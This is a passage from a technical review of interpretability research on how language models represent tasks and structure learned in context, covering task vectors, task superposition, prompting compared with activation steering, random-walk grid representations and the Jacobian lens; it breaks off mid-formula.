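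The researchers also found task-detection latents, which are active when an example has just completed a task. About 97 percent of their activation falls on the answers in the examples. Ablating their directions reduced the activity of the matching task-execution latents, even with the attention patterns held fixed. This suggests that information passes from the answers in the examples to the next arrow, by a route similar to the one Todd and colleagues traced through attention heads. The link between detection and execution latents was unusually weak for two tasks, and the researchers often found several competing latents for the same role.

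A few latents are enough to start a task, but running it takes much more of the network. Kharlapenko and colleagues needed about 500 pairs of a latent and a token type to preserve 60 percent of the model's performance when they searched layers 10 to 17 for the components involved, but only 10 to 60 pairs when they restricted the ablation to layers 11 and 12.

### When the task can be transferred

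Both the execution latents and the original task vectors occur at the position just before an answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, by Li, Campbell and colleagues, examined other positions. Its prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. The researchers patched the activations from each of these formatting tokens into the same token in a prompt without examples. They used 14 simple tasks and three Gemma 3 models.

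In most tasks, only the colon just before the answer held a representation that could transfer the task. Patching the other formatting tokens produced almost no correct answers. Yet linear probes could identify the task almost perfectly from all of these tokens once the prompt had shown one complete example. Differences in vocabulary between tasks could make some of them easy to identify, but the probes remained accurate on nine list tasks with the same vocabulary.

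The vectors at the final colon improved with more examples in the prompt, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The exceptions were two tasks that involved counting the colors or fruits in a list of three words. The models learned these tasks from examples, but even after 32 examples the vector restored less than half of the models' accuracy. Counting may require intermediate results that a single vector does not hold.

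When an answer had several parts, the vector sometimes covered only the first. For example, one task turns "opponent, iDisk" into "ally, Apple", giving the opposite of the word and the maker of the product. The vector from the colon could trigger the opposite but not the maker. Activations from the comma before a later part, when patched into the same comma, produced that part correctly 20 to 46 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for activations from the colon. The model seems to prepare each part shortly before producing it.

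These tests patched one token at one layer, so a token may still play a role even if patching it does not transfer the task. The task might be spread over several tokens or layers. In some cases, patching activations from the colon after "Q" into the final colon partly restored the task, although patching them at their own position had little effect.

The information that identifies the task partly overlaps with the information that transfers it. Probes trained only on the other tokens identified the task at the final colon every time for single-output tasks and 75 to 81 percent of the time for list operations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, about 40 to 60 percent of the probe directions for the simpler tasks lay within the 20 main directions of variation among the transferable vectors, compared with 10 to 25 percent for most list tasks. A subspace fitted to identify the task can therefore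 miss much of what the model needs to perform it, even at the right token.

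## Familiar, mixed and new tasks in a prompt

Most of the task vectors described so far came from prompts with many consistent examples of one task. A prompt can also contain only one or two examples, a mixture of examples from several tasks, or examples of a task absent from the training data. If prompting navigates a space of task representations, the prompt could select a representation the model already has, blend several, or make the model build a new one from the examples.

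A path through this space is a series of activations from successive examples or from longer and longer prompts, not the movement of a single activation. The activations must all come from the same kind of token, such as the colon before an answer, where *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* found most of the transferable representations.

### A triangle of known tasks

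In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences so that they could define every task. In one setting, each sequence was a series of rolls of a biased die, and the task was the die's probabilities. In another, the task was a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. In a third, it was the weights of a linear regression. The sequences contained no label for the task, so the models had to infer it.

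The first experiments used three tasks per model. A task vector was the average activation for one task late in a long sequence, minus the average over all three tasks. Three vectors defined this way add up to zero, so they lie in a plane, where they form the corners of a triangle. In the middle layers, an activation was roughly

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν.

Here μ is the average activation at that position, the θs are the task vectors, and ν depends only on the current token. The coefficients β, which are never negative and add up to 1, closely followed the posterior probabilities of the three tasks given the sequence so far.

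Suppose die A shows a six half the time, and dice B and C each show one a tenth of the time. After one six, the probabilities of the three dice are 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. Since the task vectors add up to zero, the blend simplifies to (5/7 − 1/7)θ₁, which is 57 percent of the way from the center of the triangle to corner A. A second six raises the probability of A to 25/27 and moves the blend to 89 percent of the way.

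To test whether the models use this position, Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the activation in the plane with a randomly chosen blend, then compared the model's predictions with those the blend implies. In the Markov setting, the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It was 0.09 when they inserted only the task with the largest share in the blend, and 0.14 when they swapped two corners. The later layers therefore respond to the whole blend, not just the nearest corner.

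This account applies only when the model can summarize a sequence compactly. In a fourth setting, where each sequence contained a scattered string of balanced brackets, the activations depended on the full history of brackets, and task vectors in this sense did not exist.

### New tasks and a second subspace

Yan and colleagues then trained models on three main tasks, which supplied 90 percent of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks, which supplied the rest. They tested these models on newly drawn tasks. Models trained on few minor tasks predicted the new sequences as if they came from known tasks, which the researchers call Bayesian task retrieval. Models trained on many minor tasks relied on statistics of the sequence itself, such as how often each number had come up, which the researchers call extrapolative task learning.

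In the Markov setting, the switch came at about 150 minor tasks, mainly because each task then had less training data. With 256 minor tasks in training, the model still relied on known tasks when every minor task kept the same share of the data.

A position in a plane provides only two numbers, which isn't enough to describe every possible six-sided die. That takes five, because the probabilities of the six faces add up to 1. Yan and colleagues proved more generally that if new tasks vary in many more ways than the task subspace has dimensions, a model that predicts them accurately and smoothly must use activations outside that subspace. The theorem doesn't require these activations to be orthogonal to the subspace, but they nearly were in models trained on many minor tasks.

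Near-orthogonality is weak evidence on its own, because random directions would also be nearly orthogonal. The interventions are more informative. The researchers searched outside the task plane for a subspace of two to six dimensions whose suppression most damaged predictions on minor tasks. They then suppressed either this subspace or the task plane and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost. A loss of 100 percent equals the model's entire gain from the context.

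| Setting | Task plane suppressed: main tasks | Task plane suppressed: new tasks | Second subspace suppressed: main tasks | Second subspace suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random subspaces of the same rank reduced performance by at most 3 percent. The search guaranteed that the second subspace would be orthogonal to the plane and matter for minor tasks, but it used no data from the main tasks, so the main tasks' survival is a real finding. The effect sizes are harder to interpret because the researchers subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component in each subspace. This reverses the component instead of removing it, which may be why some losses exceed 100 percent. The separation held only in the middle layers.

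The second subspace holds running statistics of the sequence. In the last layer of the dice model, the frequencies of the numbers so far predicted the subspace's contents with an R² of 0.88. In the regression model, the contents reflected the predicted output for the current input (R² of 0.83 in layer 12), while the estimated weights explained almost none of the variation. So even when a model builds something new from the examples, the result may be closer to an answer than to a reusable description of the task.

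### Word tasks and personas in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in Qwen2.5-7B with three familiar tasks: translating English into French, giving opposites and forming the past tense. They paired these with odd tasks, such as giving a word's first letter or writing it twice ("run" becomes "runrun"). With more examples, activations for the familiar tasks approached the matching corner of the triangle, while those for the odd tasks stayed nearly orthogonal to its plane.

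The researchers repeated the measurement in 12 pretrained models, using a subspace fitted to 12 familiar tasks. At the best layer of each model, this subspace explained 51 to 70 percent of the variation for familiar tasks. For odd tasks it explained at most 12 percent, except in Gemma-3-4B, where it explained 41 percent. The researchers can't explain this exception. In a test with five familiar tasks, the largest coefficient identified the correct task about as often as chance after one example, and at least 97 percent of the time after four.

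These results show that a few examples are enough to select a known task, but they are weaker evidence that the models handle new tasks in a separate way. The subspace also explained almost nothing about ordinary prose (again except in Gemma-3-4B), so a low score doesn't show that a task is new. Some of the odd tasks may not be new to the models, since other researchers have extracted a working function vector for giving a word's first letter. A better comparison would use familiar tasks that were left out when the subspace was fitted. If those also scored near zero, the score would reflect whether a task was on the researchers' list rather than whether the model knew it. The researchers also did not intervene on the pretrained models.

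A third setting used personas instead of word tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read a list of first-person statements that fit one of three personas (psychopathic, interested in science or agreeable), followed by the words "Another statement about myself:". The psychopathic persona's coefficient rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.50 with four, 0.73 with 64 and 0.95 with 128. The researchers defined the triangle's corners using other prompts with 128 statements, so the path's ending near a corner is unsurprising. The gradual rise is more informative, but the triangle's plane explained only 5 percent of the variation with four statements, compared with 72 percent with 128.

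### Prompts that mix tasks

The position inside a triangle suggests that a prompt with examples of several tasks should produce a blend. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* tested this with prompts that contained 20 examples of each task in random order. In one set of prompts, the examples added two numbers and gave the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave one form of the correct sum a probability of 0.52 and the other three forms 0.11 to 0.22 each. In each of four such sets, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave noticeable probability to at least two tasks. However, they gave some tasks much more probability than others, and they almost never performed the task of giving a word's last letter.

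The researchers call this task superposition. It differs from feature superposition because a model could show it even with plenty of spare dimensions and orthogonal task vectors.

Task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B lay between those of the separate tasks, at positions that reflected the proportions of the examples. This was in a two-dimensional view chosen to separate the tasks, so it does not show what happened in the other dimensions. The researchers also blended two task vectors themselves,

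v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂,

and patched the result into a run without examples. The model then gave probability to both tasks' answers, but it also gave more to irrelevant outputs than it did with a mixed prompt, and the probabilities followed λ less closely. Blending task vectors is therefore enough to produce task superposition, but it reproduces only part of what a mixed prompt does.

Larger models in the Qwen-1.5 family (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) handled more tasks at once and more closely matched the proportions of the examples. The blend usually ends after the first token of the answer. Once a model writes the first token of a French number, that token is part of the context, and the model continues in French.

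### Averaging or inference

Blending has two simple explanations. A model might infer which task produced the prompt, as the dice models appear to do, or it might just average contributions from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures something close to the second, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) tested it for function vectors by rebuilding the function vector of a whole prompt as a weighted sum of vectors for its individual examples, with the same weights for every prompt. The fit was much better than in controls designed to rule out trivial explanations.

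Mixed prompts can help separate the explanations. In another experiment from *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a small GPT-2 model learned to copy one character from a string of eight, and each training prompt used a single position throughout. The researchers then gave it prompts in which some examples copied the second character and others the sixth. With equal numbers of each, the model gave each answer a probability of about one half, and the probabilities followed the proportions as the mix changed. Inferring a single task for the whole prompt would not produce this result, because each kind of example would rule out the other task and leave none. Averaging predicts the result, as does a subtler kind of inference in which each example has its own task and the query's task comes from the same mixture.

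A plain average fits the dice models less well. If the models averaged the contributions of the rolls, a second six would leave the blend unchanged after the first, but the coefficients followed the posterior, which keeps rising. The persona experiment does not settle whether the model averages or infers. With 32 statements from two personas, the coefficient for one persona followed its share of the statements almost linearly, with a correlation of 0.985. But 32 statements move the coefficient only part of the way to a corner, and inference could also look almost linear over such a limited range.

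### Instructions and examples

A prompt can set the same task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or with examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, using function vectors for about 50 tasks. They adapted Todd and colleagues' method for examples to find the attention heads that matter for instructions. In their corrupted prompts, unrelated text of similar length and probability replaced the instruction.

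Adding the resulting instruction vectors to prompts with no instruction or examples raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models. But the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt were mostly different, with only four in common in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

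Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. Part of this gain may come from the size of the intervention, because adding the same vector twice sometimes did equally well. Davidson and colleagues also paired the heads found with one kind of prompt with activations recorded from the other. Heads found with instructions worked better with activations from examples than heads found with examples did with activations from instructions. Instruction vectors were generally more effective in models that had been post-trained to follow instructions, while vectors from examples already worked well in models without post-training.

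Different heads could still write to the same subspace, so these results do not rule out a shared representation. In the few heads that both kinds of prompt used, the outputs became more similar in later layers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge only that their method did not find a common representation, not that none exists. Patching a subspace fitted to example prompts into prompts with instructions would test more directly whether the two share a representation.

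In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared how examples and instructions in a prompt change the activations of the text they apply to. They used sentences labeled for sentiment, topic and intent, and measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the activations by category. Examples made the categories easier to separate in the sentence's own tokens, starting in the early to middle layers. Instructions had little effect on those tokens and acted mainly at the last token. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, which may have weakened the effect of instructions.

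Easier separation did not always produce better answers. With five examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from below 10 percent to about 60 percent depending on the examples, yet the categories were almost equally separable in the best and worst runs. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that in the bad runs, the final step that turns activations into words did not use the separation. When they consistently swapped the labels, such as "Anger" for joyful sentences, the categories also stayed separable, but the model did not learn the new labels.

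Examples of topic classification also made sentiment categories easier to separate in the sentence's tokens, though less than examples of sentiment did. At the last token in the late layers, however, more examples of one task made the categories of the others harder to separate. A prompt can therefore improve the representation of many properties in the middle of the network and favor only the relevant one near the output.

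### Prompting and steering

Steering can produce some of the same behavior as a prompt, which raises the question of whether the two act on the same thing inside the model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat both as changes to a belief, meaning the probability that a model's answers imply for a concept such as a persona. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona's yes-or-no answers to questions about itself. They also added a steering vector for the persona at different strengths. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, their model is

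log(p/(1 − p)) = b + a·m + γN^(1−α).

Here N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and b is the starting belief. The constants a and γ weight the steering and the examples, respectively, and α makes each further example count for less. If b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and α = 1/2, then without steering the answer is more likely than not to fit the persona once √N exceeds 4, which means more than 16 examples. Steering with strength 1 lowers this crossover to 9 examples, and strength −1 raises it to 25.

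For five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The formula also predicted the crossover points well. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so the effect was not just a general preference for "yes". Yan and colleagues found a matching change in the activations. In the same question format, the coefficient for the persona had a correlation of 0.92 with the log-odds of its answers as the number of examples increased.

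Bigelow and colleagues interpret examples as evidence and steering as a change in the prior, the belief before any evidence. But the formula only adds two terms, so two separate mechanisms that both raise the score of the same answer could fit it equally well. Experimenters could test for a shared mechanism by removing the steering direction while keeping the examples in the prompt. If the examples act through that direction, they should lose most of their effect.

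The formula covers only concepts with two alternatives, such as having a persona or not, and it fails for very strong steering. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini.

Changing the instruction in a prompt can alter a model's activations in ways that adding a single steering vector cannot. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models the same stories or images with different instructions, such as naming a story's topic or its emotion. They then looked for the simplest map from the activations under one instruction to those under the other. Adding the same vector to every activation explained part of the change, and rotating and uniformly rescaling them all explained more. But neither operation can change which stories are closest together, so a map that turns clusters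 by topic into clusters by emotion has to stretch some directions more than others. An affine map, which can also mix dimensions freely, was the simplest one that nearly recovered the new arrangement, and it improved the model's answers correspondingly.

Steering usually adds a vector with the same strength at every token, or only at a single token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that a prompt acts more like steering with a different strength at each token, and proposes steering methods that copy this.

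In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, adding a steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could produce exactly. This is because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Even if the vector is chosen so that one activation matches a prompt's, the next token's activation will almost surely differ. The researchers also tested three language models and found no prompts whose activations came close to the steered ones.

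This is consistent with the shared-belief account, which concerns one quantity that can be read from an activation rather than the whole vector. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation. This applies even to two prompts that set the same task with different examples. They can still share a position in a task subspace, and steering can change that position even if the rest of the activation matches no prompt.

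## Words arranged in a grid by the context

The prompts described so far set a task, but a prompt can also give familiar words new relations to one another. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "opera", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk over the grid, a long list in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbor of the word before it. After enough steps, the model's average activations for the 16 words formed a grid, even though the prompt never mentions one.

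The model learns to represent days and months in circles during training, but it doesn't learn a grid arrangement for the words in this section, so the grid must come from the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether the model uses the grid.

### From a random walk to a grid

Park and colleagues produced the picture in three steps:

1. Run the model on 16 walks, each starting from a different word.
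2. Take one layer's activations for the most recent 50 tokens and average those that belong to the same word. This gives 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers.
3. Find the first two principal components of the 16 vectors and plot each word's position along them.

The plot showed no grid early in the walk, but later showed a clear one at layer 26 of 32. The researchers also arranged words in a ring and prompted the model with pairs of neighbors. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

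A flat plot of such a large space can mislead, so Park and colleagues also computed the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i and the sum runs over pairs of neighbors. Low energy means that neighbors have similar activations. If the words A, B and C form a line and sit at positions 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping B and C raises it to 4 + 1 = 5. The energy would be zero if all the words had the same activation, but the plots rule this out.

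The researchers proved that if activations have the lowest possible energy for a given amount of spread, plotting them on their first two principal components reproduces the graph. The cosine similarity between the model's components and the ideal ones was about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for a honeycomb. On a four-by-four grid, the ideal coordinates of the rows are 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap is wider than the outer two. The model's grid also had a wider middle gap. Park and colleagues attributed this to the inner words appearing more often in a walk, but the lowest-energy arrangement has this shape anyway.

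The model kept the structure it had learned in training even as context added a new one. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, the first two components still showed the usual circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order.

### Accuracy and the order of events

Accuracy here is the total probability the model gives to the current word's neighbors. Words on the grid have three neighbors on average, so guessing would score 3/16, or 19 percent. Accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, and larger graphs needed more context before the quick rise began. The energy reached its minimum shortly before that rise. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first finds the structure and then uses it to predict.

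They considered whether the model might copy neighbors from the prompt. In a sequence of 100 words drawn at random from a ring of 50, a given word has an 87 percent chance, or 1 − (49/50)¹⁰⁰, of appearing at least once and a 60 percent chance of appearing at least twice. The model's accuracy did not follow the curve for either probability, but this only rules out perfect copying after one or two appearances. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the task, treats its copying baselines only as a sign of when copying becomes possible.

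Park and colleagues also changed the first two or three components of the activation for the last word in the prompt to match another word's average. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word.

| Change to the activation | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% |

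The coordinates clearly affect the output. However, these components are also the main directions that distinguish the 16 words. Changing the coordinates makes the activation look like that of a different word, and the model might then predict that word's successors without using the grid.

### The copying explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the grid in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy reached about 90 percent after about 1,000 tokens, and argued that the model does not need a map to do this. An induction circuit is a well-known copying mechanism made of two kinds of attention heads. Previous-token heads copy information about each token into the next position. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "apple bird" appeared earlier, the circuit predicts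 "bird" after the next "apple". Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbors, so every copied word is a valid step.

To find these heads, Arditi gave the model random sequences that repeat, and ranked all 1,024 heads by how closely their attention followed each pattern. He then set the outputs of the top heads to zero during the grid task.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
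| 32 random heads outside both top groups | about 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% |

Removing the 32 previous-token heads destroyed the grid, but removing the 32 induction heads did not. A model can therefore have a clear grid in its activations and still predict poorly.

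Arditi explains the grid as a by-product of the previous-token heads combined with the averaging. These heads add information about the previous word to the current activation, and in a walk the previous word is always a neighbor. Over many occurrences, a word's average becomes roughly

eᵢ + the average of eⱼ over all neighbors j,

where eᵢ is the word's original vector. Applying this step once to 16 random vectors was enough to turn a shapeless cloud into a clear grid.

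To see why this works, suppose the words on a ring start with orthogonal unit vectors. After one round of mixing, neighbors have a cosine of 2/3, words two steps apart have a cosine of 1/6, and words farther apart have a cosine of zero, so similarity falls with distance along the ring. For 16 words, the share of the variance in the first two principal components rises from 13 to 37 percent, and plotting the words on those components reproduces the ring.

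Individual activations also fit this account. When "math" came just after "plane", its activations lay between the average activations for "math" and "plane", and when it came just after "egg", they lay between the averages for "math" and "egg".

The timing is harder to explain, as Arditi acknowledges. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so the grid should appear early. A shortage of samples can't explain the delay in the original experiment, because each average there covers about 50 activations from the 50th token onward. The activations themselves must change as the walk gets longer.

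### Does the grid help predict the next word?

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025), published eight months before Arditi's post, also explains the grid by mixing. Two of its three authors had worked on the original study. The paper assumes that attention heads spread their attention evenly over earlier occurrences of a word's neighbors. Each layer then averages over neighbors again, which leaves only patterns that vary smoothly over the graph. These averages become more precise as the walk continues, which could explain why the grid appears late. The assumptions covered more than 70 percent of the attention connections in real models, but the proof takes the attention patterns as given and leaves out the residual stream.

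The two accounts differ on which heads do the mixing. An induction head can meet Yang and colleagues' assumption, but a previous-token head does not, because it attends to a single position. Arditi's grid remained without the 32 strongest induction heads, which is evidence against Yang and colleagues' account unless many weaker heads do the same mixing. In both accounts, the energy falls because attention averages over neighbors, so the model does not need to search for the graph's structure.

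Even if the grid is a by-product of one step, the model may still use it in the next. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, ablated a three-dimensional subspace that contained the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while ablating a random subspace of the same size left it at 89.7 percent. Switching off 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28 percent, and ablating the subspace as well reduced it to 20 percent, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how these heads contribute to the task.

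This is the best evidence that the grid matters for prediction, but a random subspace is a weak control at such a low rank. The grid subspace also helps distinguish the 16 words, which copying requires too. A stricter control would ablate three other principal components of the same averages. Ransome also found that the subspace changed when the same words moved to different places on the grid. This fits neighbor mixing and suggests that the model has no general-purpose subspace for grid positions.

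Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. When both used the same 16 words in equal shares, the activations showed the two shapes in orthogonal subspaces. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend. However, principal components are always orthogonal. In a related test, the energy for the ring also rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, when it should have fallen.

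They also patched the last activation from a grid run into a ring run that ended with the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for the grid's neighbors, even for pairs that never occurred in the ring run. But those pairs could have occurred in the grid run, so the patch may have carried an answer the model had already copied. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the graph work in parallel, but their results are only consistent with this and don't establish it.

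### Using the grid for another task

If a model's activations contain a map, the model should be able to use it for more than the next step. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2-13B. They arranged 16 or 25 words in a grid or a line and confirmed that the activations came to reflect the layout. They call a representation inert in a context if it has no causal effect on the model's response there.

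In the first test, models had to predict the next word of the walk in two formats. When the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued with a neighbor. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to begin a new reply, they often failed, even though their activations reflected the layout equally well. Induction would explain the difference, because looking up what followed the current token earlier works if that token is the last word of the walk, but not if formatting tokens separate the walk from the reply.

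The second test, adaptive world modeling, required the models to use the grid layout itself. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and then asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Such pairs never appeared consecutively in the walk. The models did poorly in most settings. On the four-by-four grid, they scored about 40 percent on both the one-step and the two-step rule.

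Even this is close to what simple strategies would achieve. For the one-step rule, guessing a neighbor from the walk would score 33 percent. The two-step rule has only eight pairs on this grid, and the prompt used six of them as examples. That leaves three unused words besides the one in the question, so a model that only avoided words from the examples would also score 33 percent.

The models did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, sometimes scoring above 75 percent, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Neighbor mixing predicts this, because most words in the examples no longer follow their neighbors. Neither longer walks nor complete demonstrations of the task helped.

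Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better on lines but very poorly on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. Telling the models the grid's size improved their results but did not make them reliable. These models date from 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. Success would also be hard to interpret, because a model could reconstruct the grid in its written reasoning without using the geometry of its activations.

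### Straighter paths through activation space

The grid is a pattern in averages. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) instead studied the path that activations follow from one token to the next. For consecutive activations x₁, x₂ and x₃ at one layer, the curvature is the angle between x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. It is zero for a straight line and about 120 degrees for three unrelated activations of equal length. A straight path might make prediction easier, because the next activation would lie further along the same line.

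In Gemma-2-27B, representations of ordinary prose followed straighter paths through the middle layers than representations of the same text with its tokens shuffled. For walks on a six-by-six grid, their paths became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Across five context lengths, straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's scores for valid neighbors, but any two quantities that rise steadily with context would be highly correlated.

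Previous-token mixing would also straighten a path. If each activation is the sum of the current and previous words' vectors, and the words are all different, the angle between successive steps falls from 120 to 90 degrees. But this effect would be the same at every context length, so it can't explain why the paths keep getting straighter.

Hosseini and colleagues tested for copying by placing the exact test sequence earlier in the prompt. This barely changed the model's scores, so they argue that the model isn't relying only on copying. But the grid has 120 possible steps, counting both directions, so a walk of 1,024 tokens already contains each one eight or nine times on average. One more copy should therefore make little difference to a circuit that copies pairs.

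A harder version provides better evidence. The walk moved over 16 hidden squares, each of which produced one of four words with related meanings. The researchers kept some word pairs out of the prompt, and the model still gave these pairs higher scores than pairs from squares that weren't neighbors. Copying exact pairs can't explain this result, but looser copying might, because a circuit that also matches similar words could use what followed "cat" to predict what follows "dog".

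Straightening depended on the type of task. When prompts contained questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, the path became straighter over the formatting tokens before each answer, but not over the answers. The path over a riddle's answer was less straight with eight solved riddles in the prompt than with none. Straightening therefore seems to reflect how predictable a sequence is, and a model can learn a task from examples without straightening. Hosseini and colleagues did not change the curvature directly, so this doesn't show that straighter paths cause better predictions.

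### Separating two classes

Context can also move activations apart. *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) studied this with labels that the models could not have learned in advance. Each sentence's activation at one layer was projected onto a chosen direction, and the sentence was labeled 1 or 0 depending on the sign of the projection. The model was then given labeled sentences and had to label a new one. The directions included principal components from the 1st to the 512th.

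Across eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy improved considerably with more examples when the labels came from any of the tested components within the first eight. It remained low when they came from the 32nd, 128th or 512th component, even after hundreds of examples. Yet a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly in every case, because the researchers defined the labels that way. A distinction can therefore be easy to read from the activations but hard for the model to learn from its prompt.

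When learning succeeded, the classes moved apart in the last layer and each became more compact. Accuracy correlated with how easily a flat boundary could separate the classes (0.83) and with the number of dimensions each class spread over (−0.87). These figures combine easy and hard directions and different numbers of examples, which could affect accuracy and geometry separately. The last layer is also so close to the output that the separation may reflect only the label the model is about to give. When Kirsanov and colleagues compared good and bad runs of the same task, the classes were almost equally separable in both.

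The models' answers most closely resembled those of a learner that averages the examples in each class and chooses the class with the nearer average. Other simple learners were more accurate with the same activations, so the models did not use all the available information. Xiong and colleagues conclude that examples work best along directions that training has already made prominent.

### Visible or usable structure

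In the grid experiments, context creates a clearly visible structure, but models can use it only in a limited way. The coordinates influence next-word predictions, but copying already explains those predictions well. There is little evidence that models use the grid to infer relations that did not appear in the walk. The two-step rule tests this most clearly, and the open models barely beat simple guessing strategies on it.

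The failure could mean that the grid is only a record of which words have been neighbors, or that the models have a usable map but do not carry it over to the examples. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by patching the words' activations from the walk into the examples and the question. If accuracy on the two-step rule rose well above a third, that would show that later layers can use the grid when it is present. If accuracy stayed the same, the grid would look much more like a by-product.

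## The concepts a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either at once or later, and then tested whether the model also reasons with them. This reverses the order used by Park and colleagues, who found a grid in the activations and then looked for something the model does with it. The term "workspace" comes from a theory of conscious access in the human brain, but the researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

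### From an activation to a list of words

A small change to one activation spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at the same token and at later ones. For a single prompt, a Jacobian matrix describes these shifts. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of a final activation per unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier one. The researchers built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from these matrices:

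1. Take 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. For a given layer, compute the Jacobian from the activation at each token t to the final activation at each token t′, where t′ is t or any later token.
2. Average these matrices over all tokens and passages to get a single matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply an activation h by J to estimate what it usually contributes to final activations.
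4. Apply the model's own last step, which rescales the result and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W to score every token in the vocabulary.

In symbols,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm is the rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the words that this activation would, on average across contexts, dispose the model to say. If J is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the result is the logit lens.

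The averaging in step 2 determines which directions the lens detects. Suppose that moving an activation along direction p raises the score for "spider" by 1 in half of contexts and by 2 in the other half, while moving it along direction q raises the score by 3 in half of contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest. The average effects are 1.5 and 0, so the lens detects p but not q, even though q's effect is larger in magnitude in every context.

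Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, generalized this. For a direction v of length 1, the length of Jv is the product

a × ρ₁ × ρ₂,

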